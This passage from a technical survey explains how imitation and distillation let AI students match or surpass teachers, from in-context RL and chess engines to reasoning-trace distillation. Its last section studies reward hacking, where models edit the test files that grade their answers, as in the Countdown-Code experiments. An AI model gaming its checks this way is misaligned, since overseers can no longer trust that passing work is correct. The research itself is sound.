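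When Lee and colleagues compared algorithm distillation with DPT, they trained the algorithm distillation model to predict actions from K episodes later. They tried K = 10, 50 and 100, and 100 worked best in the Dark Room. The agents there learned each task in about 1,000 episodes, so the model was predicting actions from about a tenth of a training run ahead. There must be a limit to how many episodes can be skipped, because a record that keeps only the finished agent's episodes contains only expert behaviour, and models trained on such records did not learn to search.

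When many actors train one shared network, each actor's history contains only a fraction of the experience the network learned from. With 100 A3C actors, the network learned from about 100 episodes for every episode in one actor's history. A model that imitates one such history can therefore improve at the same rate per episode while using up to 100 times fewer steps in total. Laskin and colleagues attribute their model's advantage over its distributed source algorithms to this.

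Practice on other tasks probably also explains part of the imitator's speed. A3C starts every task with an untrained network and changes it a little at a time. The imitator was trained on thousands of histories from the same room, so in a new task it only has to identify which squares matter. It outperforms the source algorithms only in speed, since they still finished with slightly higher scores.

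### Improvement made from noise

The Vintix models were trained on artificial histories in which a fixed demonstrator acts with less and less random noise. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues proposed such histories two years earlier in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023).

Suppose the share of random actions falls evenly from 100% to 0, so that half of all the actions in the data are random. A model that matches these records predicts less noise after a record in which the noise has been falling. Once it reaches the level at the end of the records, it can stay there for the rest of the test, so its average reward over a long test is far above the average in the data. If the researchers shuffled the episodes within each record, even the best model would have no trend to use in predicting the noise in the next episode, and its average reward would be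 about the same as the data's. The extra reward therefore comes from the order of the episodes, since the episodes themselves and the loss are the same in both cases.

Beating the demonstrator itself is harder. If the noise stopped falling at 40%, an exact matcher would level off there too, because its data contains no cleaner records. A real network might continue the trend to 30% or 20%. Log loss does not reward or penalize this, and the result depends on how the network generalizes. An imitator can also outperform its data by sampling at low temperature, which makes the likelier outputs likelier still, or by keeping the best of several outputs, but these gains come from decoding rather than training.

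Manufactured histories don't always work as well as real ones. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the two on Minigrid, a set of small grid puzzles with walls, locked doors and lava. They trained on 400 tasks of each type and tested on 20 new ones. On two types of lava puzzle, the noise version averaged 0.902 and 0.918, close to the 0.918 and 0.937 of ordinary algorithm distillation. On the other four types, the noise version scored between 0.04 and 0.22, while ordinary algorithm distillation scored between 0.87 and 0.94.

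One possible reason is that any random action can ruin an attempt at a puzzle with several steps. A noisy demonstrator would then fail almost every time until the noise is low, and its record would jump from failure to success with little in between to learn from. Zhang and colleagues also ran the noise version as a baseline for their own method, so a group that specialized in it might have got better results.

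### Structure that the data collector ignored

Lee and colleagues' linear bandit experiments are the clearest case of a model outperforming the algorithm whose records it was trained on. Each task has 10 arms, and each arm a has two features, φ(a), that are the same in all tasks. Each task has its own pair of numbers, θ, and the average reward of arm a is the dot product θ·φ(a). An arm with features (1, 0) and an arm with features (−1, 0) therefore have opposite average rewards, so a good result from one is evidence against the other.

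To generate training data, Lee and colleagues ran ordinary Thompson sampling for 200 pulls per task. It keeps a separate belief about each arm, so it learns about an arm only by pulling it. They then trained DPT on a million such records, each labelled with the best arm. On new tasks, DPT had much lower regret than Thompson sampling and came close to LinUCB, which receives the arms' features in advance. DPT did not receive them and had to learn from the training tasks how the arms relate to each other.

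The regret bounds show why this helps. With K pulls, A arms and d features, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bounds grow as

Thompson sampling without the features: √(A·K)
DPT: d·√K

Here A is 10 and d is 2, so the factors in front of √K are 3.2 and 2. With 1,000 arms and the same two features, they would be 32 and 2. The factors come from upper bounds with unknown constants, so they do not prove that DPT is better by these ratios. The bound for DPT follows from its equivalence with posterior sampling, because a sampler whose prior contains the linear structure needs to learn only d numbers about each task. The bound assumes a perfect fit, as the equivalence does, and test tasks drawn from the pretraining distribution. It also requires that Thompson sampling can pull any arm, whatever the record, and this condition holds.

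The model's advantage over Thompson sampling comes from the labels and the variety of tasks. If Lee and colleagues had trained the model to predict Thompson sampling's next pull from the same records, the ideal model would have reproduced Thompson sampling, including its failure to use the structure. When the records are labelled with the best arm, minimizing the log loss trains the model to imitate a different process. The model beat Thompson sampling, which generated its records, but it remained worse than the teacher that supplied its labels and never had to explore.

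In a second experiment with the same design, Lee and colleagues fixed the goal in one corner of a dark room and scrambled the effects of the five actions, so that "left" might move the agent up. They tested DPT on 20 held-out scramblings. Given a record of 100 steps under each one, it found the best policy every time and matched the optimal return of 83.

### A better record in the input

The simplest way to get better behaviour from a fixed imitator is to show it a better record. Suppose half the agents in the training data make a good move 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Before any record, a matcher makes a good move 60% of the time, the average of the data. After a record of three good moves in a row, the probability that they came from a strong agent is

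0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³) = 0.96,

and the matcher makes the next good move 88% of the time. Its weights and its loss are the same as before. Whoever chose the record has selected the part of the data that the model imitates, and the model can approach the strong agents' 90% but not exceed it.

A model trained by algorithm distillation can continue from another agent's history given in its prompt, which the source algorithm can't do. The training histories that resemble the prompt show improvement over time, so the model goes on to improve on the performance in the prompt, and a better history gives it a head start.

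Some imitators are given a target return instead of a record of past interactions. The Decision Transformer learns to predict actions given the return that followed them, and at test time a user asks it for a high return. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that this method can fail badly, and they see little reason to expect sensible behaviour when the requested return is higher than any in the data.

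Asking an imitator for high returns can make it perform worse than its demonstrator, because selecting records by their results also selects for luck. Suppose a demonstrator chooses equally often between a safe action that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a model asked for a return of 10 always gambles. It earns 1 on average, while the demonstrator averaged 3, even though the model has matched the data for that request exactly.

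### Predicting value while imitating actions

All the methods described so far need data that contain good behaviour or improvement, or a teacher who supplies good labels. Many stored datasets have none of these. Several groups therefore use the recorded rewards to estimate the value of each situation or action. They differ in how much they let the estimate influence the actions.

Zhang and colleagues' method changes the least. As in algorithm distillation, they record agents at successive stages of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They run each stage many times to measure its average discounted return, Ĵ, and attach that number to every recorded step. The model then minimizes

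−ln P(a | record) + λ·(v − Ĵ)²,

where v is its own prediction of the value and λ sets the balance between the two terms. At test time the model writes each v into its input beside the action and reward, and later choices can depend on it. Labelling one type of Minigrid task took 400,000 extra steps of simulation.

With the value term, the model is still trained to match the action frequencies in the data rather than to favour valuable actions, but its input now includes an estimate of the recorded agent's skill. Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit by likening an imitator's adaptation to reinforcement learning, where a single unlucky episode can distort what an agent learns from its total reward, and an estimate of later rewards reduces this noise. They prove the reduction for an exact value estimate, and describe the resemblance as a working interpretation. A simpler reading is that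 the written value works like a good record in the prompt, because it indicates which stage of learning to continue.

Their ablations fit both readings. The full method did better than a version that learned to predict the value but did not write it into the input, and better than a version that wrote a number depending only on the time step. Replacing the written values with zeros at test time lowered returns on both types of task where they tried it.

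The gains over ordinary algorithm distillation are consistent but small. Average return rose by 0.003 to 0.044 across all six types of Minigrid task, where the maximum is about 1. On a door-unlocking task, it rose from 0.940 to 0.966, and the share of episodes that scored at least 5% below the previous episode fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. That share is a poor measure for weak methods, because it also counts a zero that follows another zero as a fall. The share rose on one type of lava puzzle. These are comparisons between imitators, so they do not show that the model beat PPO.

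### Weighting the good actions

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, go a step further by letting the value estimate change the loss on actions. They use the *advantage* of an action, A(s, a), which is the expected return after taking it, minus the expected return in that situation when the demonstrator acts as usual. Each recorded action then counts in the log loss with a weight of

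exp(A(s, a) / η),

so actions that turned out better than usual count for more. A smaller η makes the differences in weight larger.

In the example of the three replies, the demonstrator's mean reward is 1.38, so the replies have advantages of −0.38, 0.62 and 8.62. With η = 1, which Dong and colleagues use in all their experiments, one example of the 10-point reply counts as much as about 8,100 examples of the 1-point reply. Minimizing the weighted loss gives the same result as minimizing ordinary log loss on data that contains these extra copies. The model then gives the 10-point reply 98% of the time.

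Dong and colleagues prove more generally that the weighted loss leads to the policy that maximizes the advantage minus η times the KL divergence from the demonstrator, which is the penalized reward maximization that Korbak and colleagues analysed. Training still uses log loss, but it is no longer pure distribution matching, because it matches the data after they have been reweighted by reward. As η grows, the weights all approach 1 and the method gradually becomes behaviour cloning again.

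In practice the advantages are unknown. They are hard to estimate for each task separately, because the stored records aren't labeled by task and one record is too short for a reliable estimate. Dong and colleagues instead train two more transformers on all the records together. Given the earlier part of a record, one predicts the return from a situation and the other predicts the return after an action. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated advantage. They prove that the weighted policy does better than the recorded one on average over tasks if the advantages are small. If the advantages are large, their bound can be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

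The Dark Room training records came from a policy that took the optimal action with some probability at each step and a random one otherwise. The probability was set to keep the average reward below 30% of the optimum. Plain behaviour cloning on these records, with the same network but no weights, did poorly on 20 new goals over 40 episodes. The weighted version started below DPT and algorithm distillation but overtook both. Because it differed from behaviour cloning only in the weights, this is the most direct evidence here that a reward-based term can make an imitator outperform the process it was trained on.

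Their bandit results are harder to interpret. On linear bandits with 20 arms and 10 features, the weighted model had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling and slightly higher regret than DPT. But neither classical algorithm uses the features, so some of the model's advantage over them probably comes from shared structure, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Weighting the training data can only promote actions that are already in it. Dong and colleagues say their method needs demonstrators that earn reasonable rewards, and they consider it highly unlikely that a model could infer near-optimal actions from records of random behavior alone.

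### Replacing the imitation loss

Q-learning can do more with random records, because it does not treat the recorded action as a label. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues made the case for using it on stored data in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025). Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, drop the imitation loss altogether. Their transformer reads the record x_t and outputs an estimate Q(x_t, a) of the total future reward for each action a. Training minimizes the squared difference between Q(x_t, a_t), for the action the demonstrator took, and the target

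r_t + max_a′ Q(x_{t+1}, a′).

The training target is the reward that followed plus the model's own estimate for the best next action, whether or not the demonstrator took it. At test time, the model takes the action with the highest estimate. The recorded actions determine which estimates the data can correct, but the loss does not favor repeating those actions.

The four kinds of training give very different results on the three replies, if each reaches its optimum:

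| Training | Role of the reward | 10-point reply | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | none | 1% | 1.38 |
| Log loss with a value prediction (Zhang and colleagues) | describes the demonstrator's skill | 1% | 1.38 |
| Weighted log loss, η = 1 (Dong and colleagues) | tilts the data | 98% | 9.85 |
| Q-targets (Lin, Xiong and colleagues) | defines the target | 100% | 10 |

If the 10-point reply gets its score by exploiting the scoring program, the last two methods learn to give it almost every time, even though the demonstrator rarely did.

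Lin, Xiong and colleagues compared training on Q-targets with training a transformer to predict the recorded actions. On linear bandits with 10 arms, five features and 200 pulls, they trained both on 100,000 records, either of random pulls or of LinUCB. Q-targets had lower regret with either kind of data. The imitator's regret depended strongly on the share of expert records, while regret with Q-targets changed little. Random pulls are useless to copy, but they provide reward data for every arm.

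They also removed parts of the method in the Dark Room. The scores are mean rewards over 300 test episodes:

| Version | Random data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.46 | 18.29 |
| Actual return as the target | 9.33 | 13.77 |
| No record in the input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Without the record, the model cannot infer where the goal is. When the target is the actual return, the model learns the value of an action followed by the demonstrator's usual behaviour, which is low when that behaviour is random. The full method learns the value of an action followed by the actions it estimates to be best. The margins of error, about 3 to 4 points for the versions with a record, cover variation between episodes but not between training runs. Lin, Xiong and colleagues also report that random data can beat expert data in this room, whereas expert data does better in these scores.

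The evidence is weaker outside small rooms. On a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, the model trained on Q-targets reached the goal in 35.9% of attempts and the imitator in 27.0%. These averages exclude every checkpoint that scored zero, and the standard deviations between training runs are above 11 points. On two simulated kitchen tasks, the differences were 2.4 points or less. A variant for school mathematics problems improved on behaviour cloning by 1.81% on average. Learning from Q-targets did not show the same advantage in Key-to-Door with expert records, where rewards are very rare.

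The theory behind the method requires the data to cover what an optimal policy would do. One factor in the error bound is √L, where 1/L is the smallest nonzero probability with which the demonstrator produces any history and next action. If the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random among 10 arms, any given sequence of 200 pulls has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, so √L is at least 10¹⁰⁰ and the bound is too loose to be informative about the bandit experiment. Lin, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions do not guarantee a small L when the model conditions on long histories.

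Poor coverage can also lead the imitator to choose actions whose values it overestimates. Nothing in the data corrects the estimated value of an action the demonstrator did not take, so some of these estimates will be too high by chance. The target and the final choice both take the maximum, so they tend to select these overestimates. Pure log loss avoids this at its optimum by giving such actions zero probability. In bandit tests over five training runs, Lin, Xiong and colleagues found that softer versions of the maximum reduced these harmful choices but did not eliminate them. Adding a standard penalty on the values of unfamiliar actions brought no statistically reliable further improvement.

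## Imitating experts and search procedures

In the Dark Room, a model trained on experts that had finished learning never learned to look for the goal, because the experts already knew where it was. In chess, both players see the whole board, so an imitator has nearly all the information its teacher used and can copy an expert without seeing that expert learn. Chess ratings also measure the copy's strength well. They rise after wins and fall after losses, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points in their games.

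### Human players and a chess engine as teachers

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues trained nine networks, called Maia, on games from the chess site Lichess. Each network learned to predict the human's next move from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 up to 1900. Maia plays the move its network gives the highest probability, without looking ahead.

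Each Maia predicted human moves best at or slightly above the level it was trained on, where it was right 51 to 53% of the time, and did worse on players further away in either direction. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, chose the human's move 33 to 41% of the time. Limiting how far Stockfish could look ahead made it weaker but not more like a weak human, since every version matched the strongest players best. Maia also predicted human blunders best. Adding a small search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

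These tests show that an imitator can pick up the habits of a particular skill level, but even one that matches players' moves well may not play at their strength. Suppose 40% of players at some level find the good move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly between six different mistakes. A program that always picks the most common move would play the good one every time. To play as weakly as the people it imitates, it would have to sample moves from its predicted probabilities.

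Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, also took their positions from Lichess but discarded the human moves. For each position in 10 million games, they had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take one machine about 24 years. They sorted the estimates into 128 bins and trained a transformer to predict the bin, using a slightly smoothed log loss. Their program plays the legal move with the highest chance of winning, as estimated by the network.

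The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish, playing with the same 50 milliseconds per move, had a rating of 2713, so the student might appear to have overtaken its teacher. But Stockfish earned that rating mostly against other programs, and against them the student's rating was only 2299. In a separate tournament between programs, the results were similar:

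| Program | How it learned | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | Stockfish's evaluations | no | 2025 |
| Transformer, 136 million | Stockfish's evaluations | no | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270 million | Stockfish's evaluations | no | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | an earlier Stockfish's evaluations | yes | 2711 |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | its own search | no | 1777 |
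| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | its own search | yes | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | its own search | no | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | its own search | yes | 2858 |

The best student was rated 412 points below its teacher, so it would be expected to score about 9% against it. The student's Lichess rating also reflects a little help from Stockfish. The network sometimes switched between several winning plans without finishing the game, so when it gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's move.

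Larger students came closer to the teacher, but a better teacher made little difference to a small student. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long per move, the small network's score on a set of chess puzzles went from 84.0% to 83.3%, so the limit at that size is probably the student's capacity. The training target also mattered. With 40 million training examples of each kind, a network that predicted only Stockfish's best move finished about 250 points below networks that predicted its evaluations. The best move alone doesn't show whether the alternatives were nearly as good or lost immediately.

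The positions in both studies came from ordinary players on Lichess, where the average rating is about 1500. Maia learned to play like those players, while the transformer learned to judge positions somewhat like Stockfish. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the studies also differ in network size and in several other ways. But it fits the earlier finding about DPT, that the ideal imitator depends on who supplied the labels rather than on who collected the records.

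### AlphaZero's teacher

Stockfish was a fixed teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues say that a student trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, trains with the same kind of loss but has a teacher that improves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that begins with a network whose weights are random:

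1. For a position s, the network produces a probability p_a for each move a, and an estimate v of the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win.
2. A program called Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations from s. At each step, it favours moves that it has tried less often, that have a high p_a, and that have led to positions with a high v.
3. The share of simulations that began with each move becomes a new distribution, π. The program plays a move from π, for both sides, until the game ends with a result z.
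4. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss below on positions from these games, and new games use the updated network.

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a ln p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict results. The middle term is the log loss, with the search as the demonstrator. The last term keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, and the search runs 400 simulations. The continuations after A turn out worse than expected, so the search tries A 100 times, B 280 times and C 20 times. These shares give a target π of 25, 70 and 5%. The log loss at this position is 1.09, and its minimum is 0.75, when the network's probabilities equal π. Once training has moved the network towards π, the next search gives B the highest initial probability and spends more of its simulations on the replies to B. This makes the search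 stronger, and its next target is better too.

The loop works because searching with a network produces better moves than the network does on its own. In the tournament, a search of 400 simulations made AlphaZero about 690 points stronger than its move probabilities alone, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, about 570 points stronger. Without the search, the network would be copying moves drawn from its own probabilities, so the log loss would already be at its minimum and training would on average change nothing.

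The game's result trains v, which guides the search, and the search produces the distribution that the network copies. The result does not multiply the log loss on moves, unlike the advantage in the weighted imitation of Dong and colleagues. Each round is therefore plain distribution matching, although the loop as a whole maximizes reward.

After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialized processors generating games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at one second per move. It then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match, though some people later disputed the match conditions. Maia uses the same framework as AlphaZero but trains on human games instead of games the program plays against itself. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that 12 million games, the number each Maia model trained on, are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play.

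A network trained this way can keep much of the search's strength when it plays without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, as grandmaster-level when it plays from its move probabilities alone. In the researchers' own small test, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

### Tuning algorithms as teachers

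A model can also imitate an algorithm that improves its answers by trial and error. Tuning algorithms, for example, choose settings for training a neural network, such as the learning rate, by trying a setting, measuring the result and suggesting another. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers*, trained a model called OptFormer on records of such runs. The records included about 750,000 tuning runs at Google and 20 million that the researchers generated with seven known algorithms, from random search to a method that models the results statistically.

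The generated records begin with the name of the algorithm that produced them, so a user can choose which algorithm OptFormer imitates. Chen and colleagues report that one model could imitate all seven algorithms. This is algorithm distillation with a label for the source algorithm. OptFormer also predicts the result of each trial, which the models of Laskin and colleagues did not have to do.

Chen and colleagues expect imitation alone to do no better than the source algorithm, so they draw 100 suggestions from their imitator, OptFormer, and pick the one that scores best on the model's own predictions. One such score is the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as 0. If the best accuracy so far is 0.70, a setting sure to give 0.71 scores 0.01. A setting that gives 0.80 half the time and 0.50 otherwise scores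 0.05, so OptFormer would choose the second setting.

OptFormer makes this final choice by maximizing a predicted reward, so it can choose rare suggestions more often than the imitator proposes them. If the imitator proposes some setting once in a thousand tries, the setting appears among 100 suggestions 9.5% of the time, and OptFormer picks it whenever it has the highest predicted reward. The imitator still limits the search, because OptFormer can only choose from those 100 suggestions.

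### Copying the steps of a search

OptFormer copies an algorithm's suggestions but not the computation behind each one. In *procedure cloning*, a model learns to predict the intermediate steps of the teacher's computation before it predicts the action. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, write the loss for a situation s, steps x_0 to x_L and action a as

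−ln P(a | x, s) − Σ_l ln P(x_l | earlier steps, s).

Yang and colleagues' simplest expert solves mazes by breadth-first search. It marks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, continuing until it reaches the goal, and then traces its path back. They saved a picture of the marked squares after each expansion and trained a network to predict the next picture from the current one. In a new maze, the network predicts one picture after another until the path reaches the start, and then takes the first step along it.

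On 32×32 mazes, behaviour cloning succeeded in nearly all the training mazes but none of the new ones, while procedure cloning generalized to new mazes. The networks trained on at most 40 mazes, and the test used only ten. Training a network to predict the search steps alongside the action, without making the action depend on them, did not help in the large mazes. The steps therefore seem to help because the model uses them to compute the action.

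Yang and colleagues copied less of the procedure when the teacher was more complicated. For a set of simplified Atari games, the teacher was a Monte Carlo tree search, whose whole tree would have been difficult to record. They recorded only the best future the search had found and trained the model to predict it backwards from the final screen, so the model saw no examples of the search considering and rejecting alternatives. The model still played better than the search in harder games and in games that sometimes repeated the previous move instead of obeying the new one. Yang and colleagues say the search would have needed extensive tuning for the less predictable games, so the model was not compared with the strongest possible search there.

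*Thought Cloning* (2023) applies a similar idea to written thoughts and reports better performance than behaviour cloning on unfamiliar tasks, though the thoughts came from a program rather than people.

A language model can write out a whole search as text, including the failed attempts. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target number varies. With 25, 5, 3 and 2 and a target of 26, a search might try 25 + 5 = 30, 30 − 3 = 27 and 27 − 2 = 25, which misses the target, and go back to the beginning. It might then find 25 − 5 = 20, 3 × 2 = 6 and 20 + 6 = 26.

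Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 such searches with 12 simple strategies, and only about 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained one model on the searches and another on only the shortest correct solutions to the same problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51% and the model trained on solutions solved 26%, even though the second model's training data contained far more correct answers. The scoring favours the model trained on searches, because an output counts as correct if it contains the solution anywhere, and a search can try many combinations while the other model gives only one.

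The model that searched did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, but its task was harder because it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself. It didn't mainly copy any single strategy. The states it visited overlapped most with one depth-first strategy, at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The model improved further only when the researchers added a reward. In one method, they had the model generate searches, kept 100,000 that reached the target, trained it on those and repeated the process. The other was a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches. The improved models solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

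### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can be teachers in the same way. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the company first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the right format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For the final R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training. In one stage, the model generated candidate answers, and DeepSeek trained it on the best of them, along with other data. This resembles one round of AlphaZero's loop, with a selection rule in place of the search.

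DeepSeek then trained smaller models on R1's reasoning by supervised learning. The same analysis reports that these models did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning, and that the two largest beat OpenAI's o1-mini on some coding and mathematics tasks. As with the rare 10-point reply, reinforcement learning can't strengthen a solution that a small model almost never produces, but supervised learning can train the model on a larger model's solutions.

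In the usual recipe, which *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) sets out, a teacher answers many questions, the developers keep only the responses with the correct final answer, and the student minimizes log loss on them. *HEAL* (2026) splits the loss into the reasoning p and the answer a to a question q:

L = −Σ_t ln P(p_t | q, earlier reasoning) − Σ_k ln P(a_k | q, p, earlier answer).

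If the reasoning is 1,900 words long and the answer 100, about 95% of the predictions concern the reasoning.

Training a student only on the teacher's correct responses can make it better than the teacher. The filter acts as a reward, even though the student's loss has no reward term. Suppose a teacher uses two methods equally often, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, so it scores 50% overall. Of its correct responses, 90% use the better method. A student that matches this data, and carries out both methods as well as the teacher, scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

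The filter can't supply solutions the teacher never found, so the teacher's competence limits the data. The method in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) drops a problem if the teacher has no correct solution to it. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combines a teacher with a reward for correct answers. With this combination, the share of questions the student failed on every attempt dropped quickly and stayed lower than with the teacher or the reward alone.

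The same work tests whether the student also copies properties of the teacher that earn no reward. The teacher was the student with its randomness raised or lowered to push the student's entropy towards 0.5. The student's entropy followed the teacher's when training included the teacher, but not when training used only rewards.

### Where the copy falls short

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that separates learning a teacher's facts from learning its skills. A model with 4 billion parameters looks up numbers in tables and combines them, either in a chain, where each result is used in the next lookup, or in a tree, where separate branches must be solved before they are joined. One teacher knows the facts but can't solve trees, and another has the tree skill.

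The student trained on the factual teacher with forward KL divergence, which is equivalent to log loss on the teacher's own outputs, recalled every fact correctly. But on an unseen tree, it ignored the branches and worked from left to right as if the tree were a chain, which was all its teacher had demonstrated.

In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher judges them. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), which weights each possible output by the student's probability Q. With this loss, the student learned trees from the skilled teacher. With the factual teacher, it kept the format perfectly but got most of the facts wrong, in one case writing 0135 instead of 8135. This is probably because the loss gives almost no weight to outputs the student considers very unlikely, so training barely corrects the student when one of them is right. The tasks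 are artificial and the published traces are only examples, but the two failures are clearly different.

Less controlled studies of language models also find that a student can reproduce the appearance of its teacher's reasoning better than the substance. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked the reasoning of distilled medical models step by step. After distillation, their final answers were more accurate, but the error rate rose in every kind of reasoning step, by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points in all but one kind and by more in that one. The student may learn to make claims as specific as its teacher's without having the teacher's medical knowledge. Filtering on final answers would not catch this, since a wrong argument can still lead to the correct choice.

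In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), the reasoning patterns of models distilled from R1 were less similar to both R1's and humans' than before distillation. R1's own patterns correlated with humans' at 0.52. This suggests that the students did not learn how R1 allocates effort, though smaller models may also need to allocate effort differently to solve the same problems. *Probing to Refine* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which distilled models can solve 5 − 2 = 3 but often fail on the inverse, 3 + 2 = 5.

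### Outputs, procedures and ways of learning

These imitators copy different things, and each needs something different in its data:

| What the imitator copies | What the data must show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's outputs | situations, with the teacher's choices or evaluations | Maia, searchless chess |
| The teacher's procedure | the steps between the situation and the choice | procedure cloning, Stream of Search, reasoning traces |
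| The teacher's way of learning | successive attempts and their results, while the teacher is still improving | algorithm distillation |

*Position* (2026) argues, without an experiment, that a student trained only on answers may match its teacher on typical questions but fail on longer or recombined ones, because it learned a shortcut instead of the teacher's checks. The results on large mazes fit this argument, but searchless chess is a partial exception. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer saw none of Stockfish's search, yet it solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, and only about 1% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. It was trained on 15 billion evaluations, while Yang and colleagues' network generalized from at most 40 mazes, so a student may need far fewer examples when the data show the procedure.

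Reasoning traces show how a model works through a problem, including its corrections and dead ends. They come from a model that has finished learning, so they do not show how reinforcement learning changed it. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) trains a student on the traces a teacher produced during its own reinforcement learning, which are closer to a learning history. The order of the traces would still matter, as it does in algorithm distillation, because a student trained on each trace separately would learn a mixture of the teacher's early and late behaviour rather than how the teacher improved.

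## Imitating agents that exploit a flawed reward

A student that imitates a teacher trained on a flawed reward may learn the teacher's reward hacks along with its skills. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated reward in a way the reward's designers did not want. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests that grade its program instead of fixing the program.

An imitator can start exploiting a flawed reward in several ways. It may copy a hack that appears in its training data, in which case removing those examples should help. It may copy the teacher's inclination to look for hacks, which can show in the data even when every final answer is honest. Or it may work out a hack from the rewards in its input, in which case the training data may contain nothing to remove. The language models that Song and colleagues tested improved in a similar way when their prompts included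 earlier attempts and scores.

### Hacks in the training data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that exactly distinguishes cheating from success. The model has to write an expression that solves a puzzle from Countdown, the arithmetic game that Gandhi and colleagues used. It can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test that checks the answer. The *proxy reward* is 1 if the test passes, and the *true reward* is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. An attempt that earns only the proxy reward counts as a hack.

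The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, produced 16,000 attempts and sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the attempts that earned the proxy reward, a common way to clean such data. This removed honest failures but not successful hacks, which also earn the reward. Of the 15,599 attempts that remained, fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were hacks.

Smaller models trained on this data by supervised learning almost never hacked, as expected from a loss that matches frequencies. Khalifa and colleagues then trained these models further with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, two learned to hack. In a second experiment, the other six went through the imitation stage first. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then hacked in 80 to 90% of attempts at their peak,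 and in over 96% in a final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and some smaller models stayed below 20%.

Even so few hacks could matter, as the rare 10-point reply does, because reinforcement learning can strengthen hacking that occurs only once in 80 attempts.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the hacks, because the models that skipped imitation also missed the honest 98.8% of examples. A second experiment is better evidence. Khalifa and colleagues fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5, 10 or 20% of them hacks. In all three small models they tested, hacking started later with 5% hacks than with 10 or 20%. With 5%, the hacking rate levelled off at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45 to 52% at the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at all three shares.

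Qwen2.5-3B is an odd case because it was one of the two models that had learned to hack without any imitation, ending at about 60%. Imitating data that was 95% honest may have partly protected it from learning to hack, although the two runs may differ in other ways.

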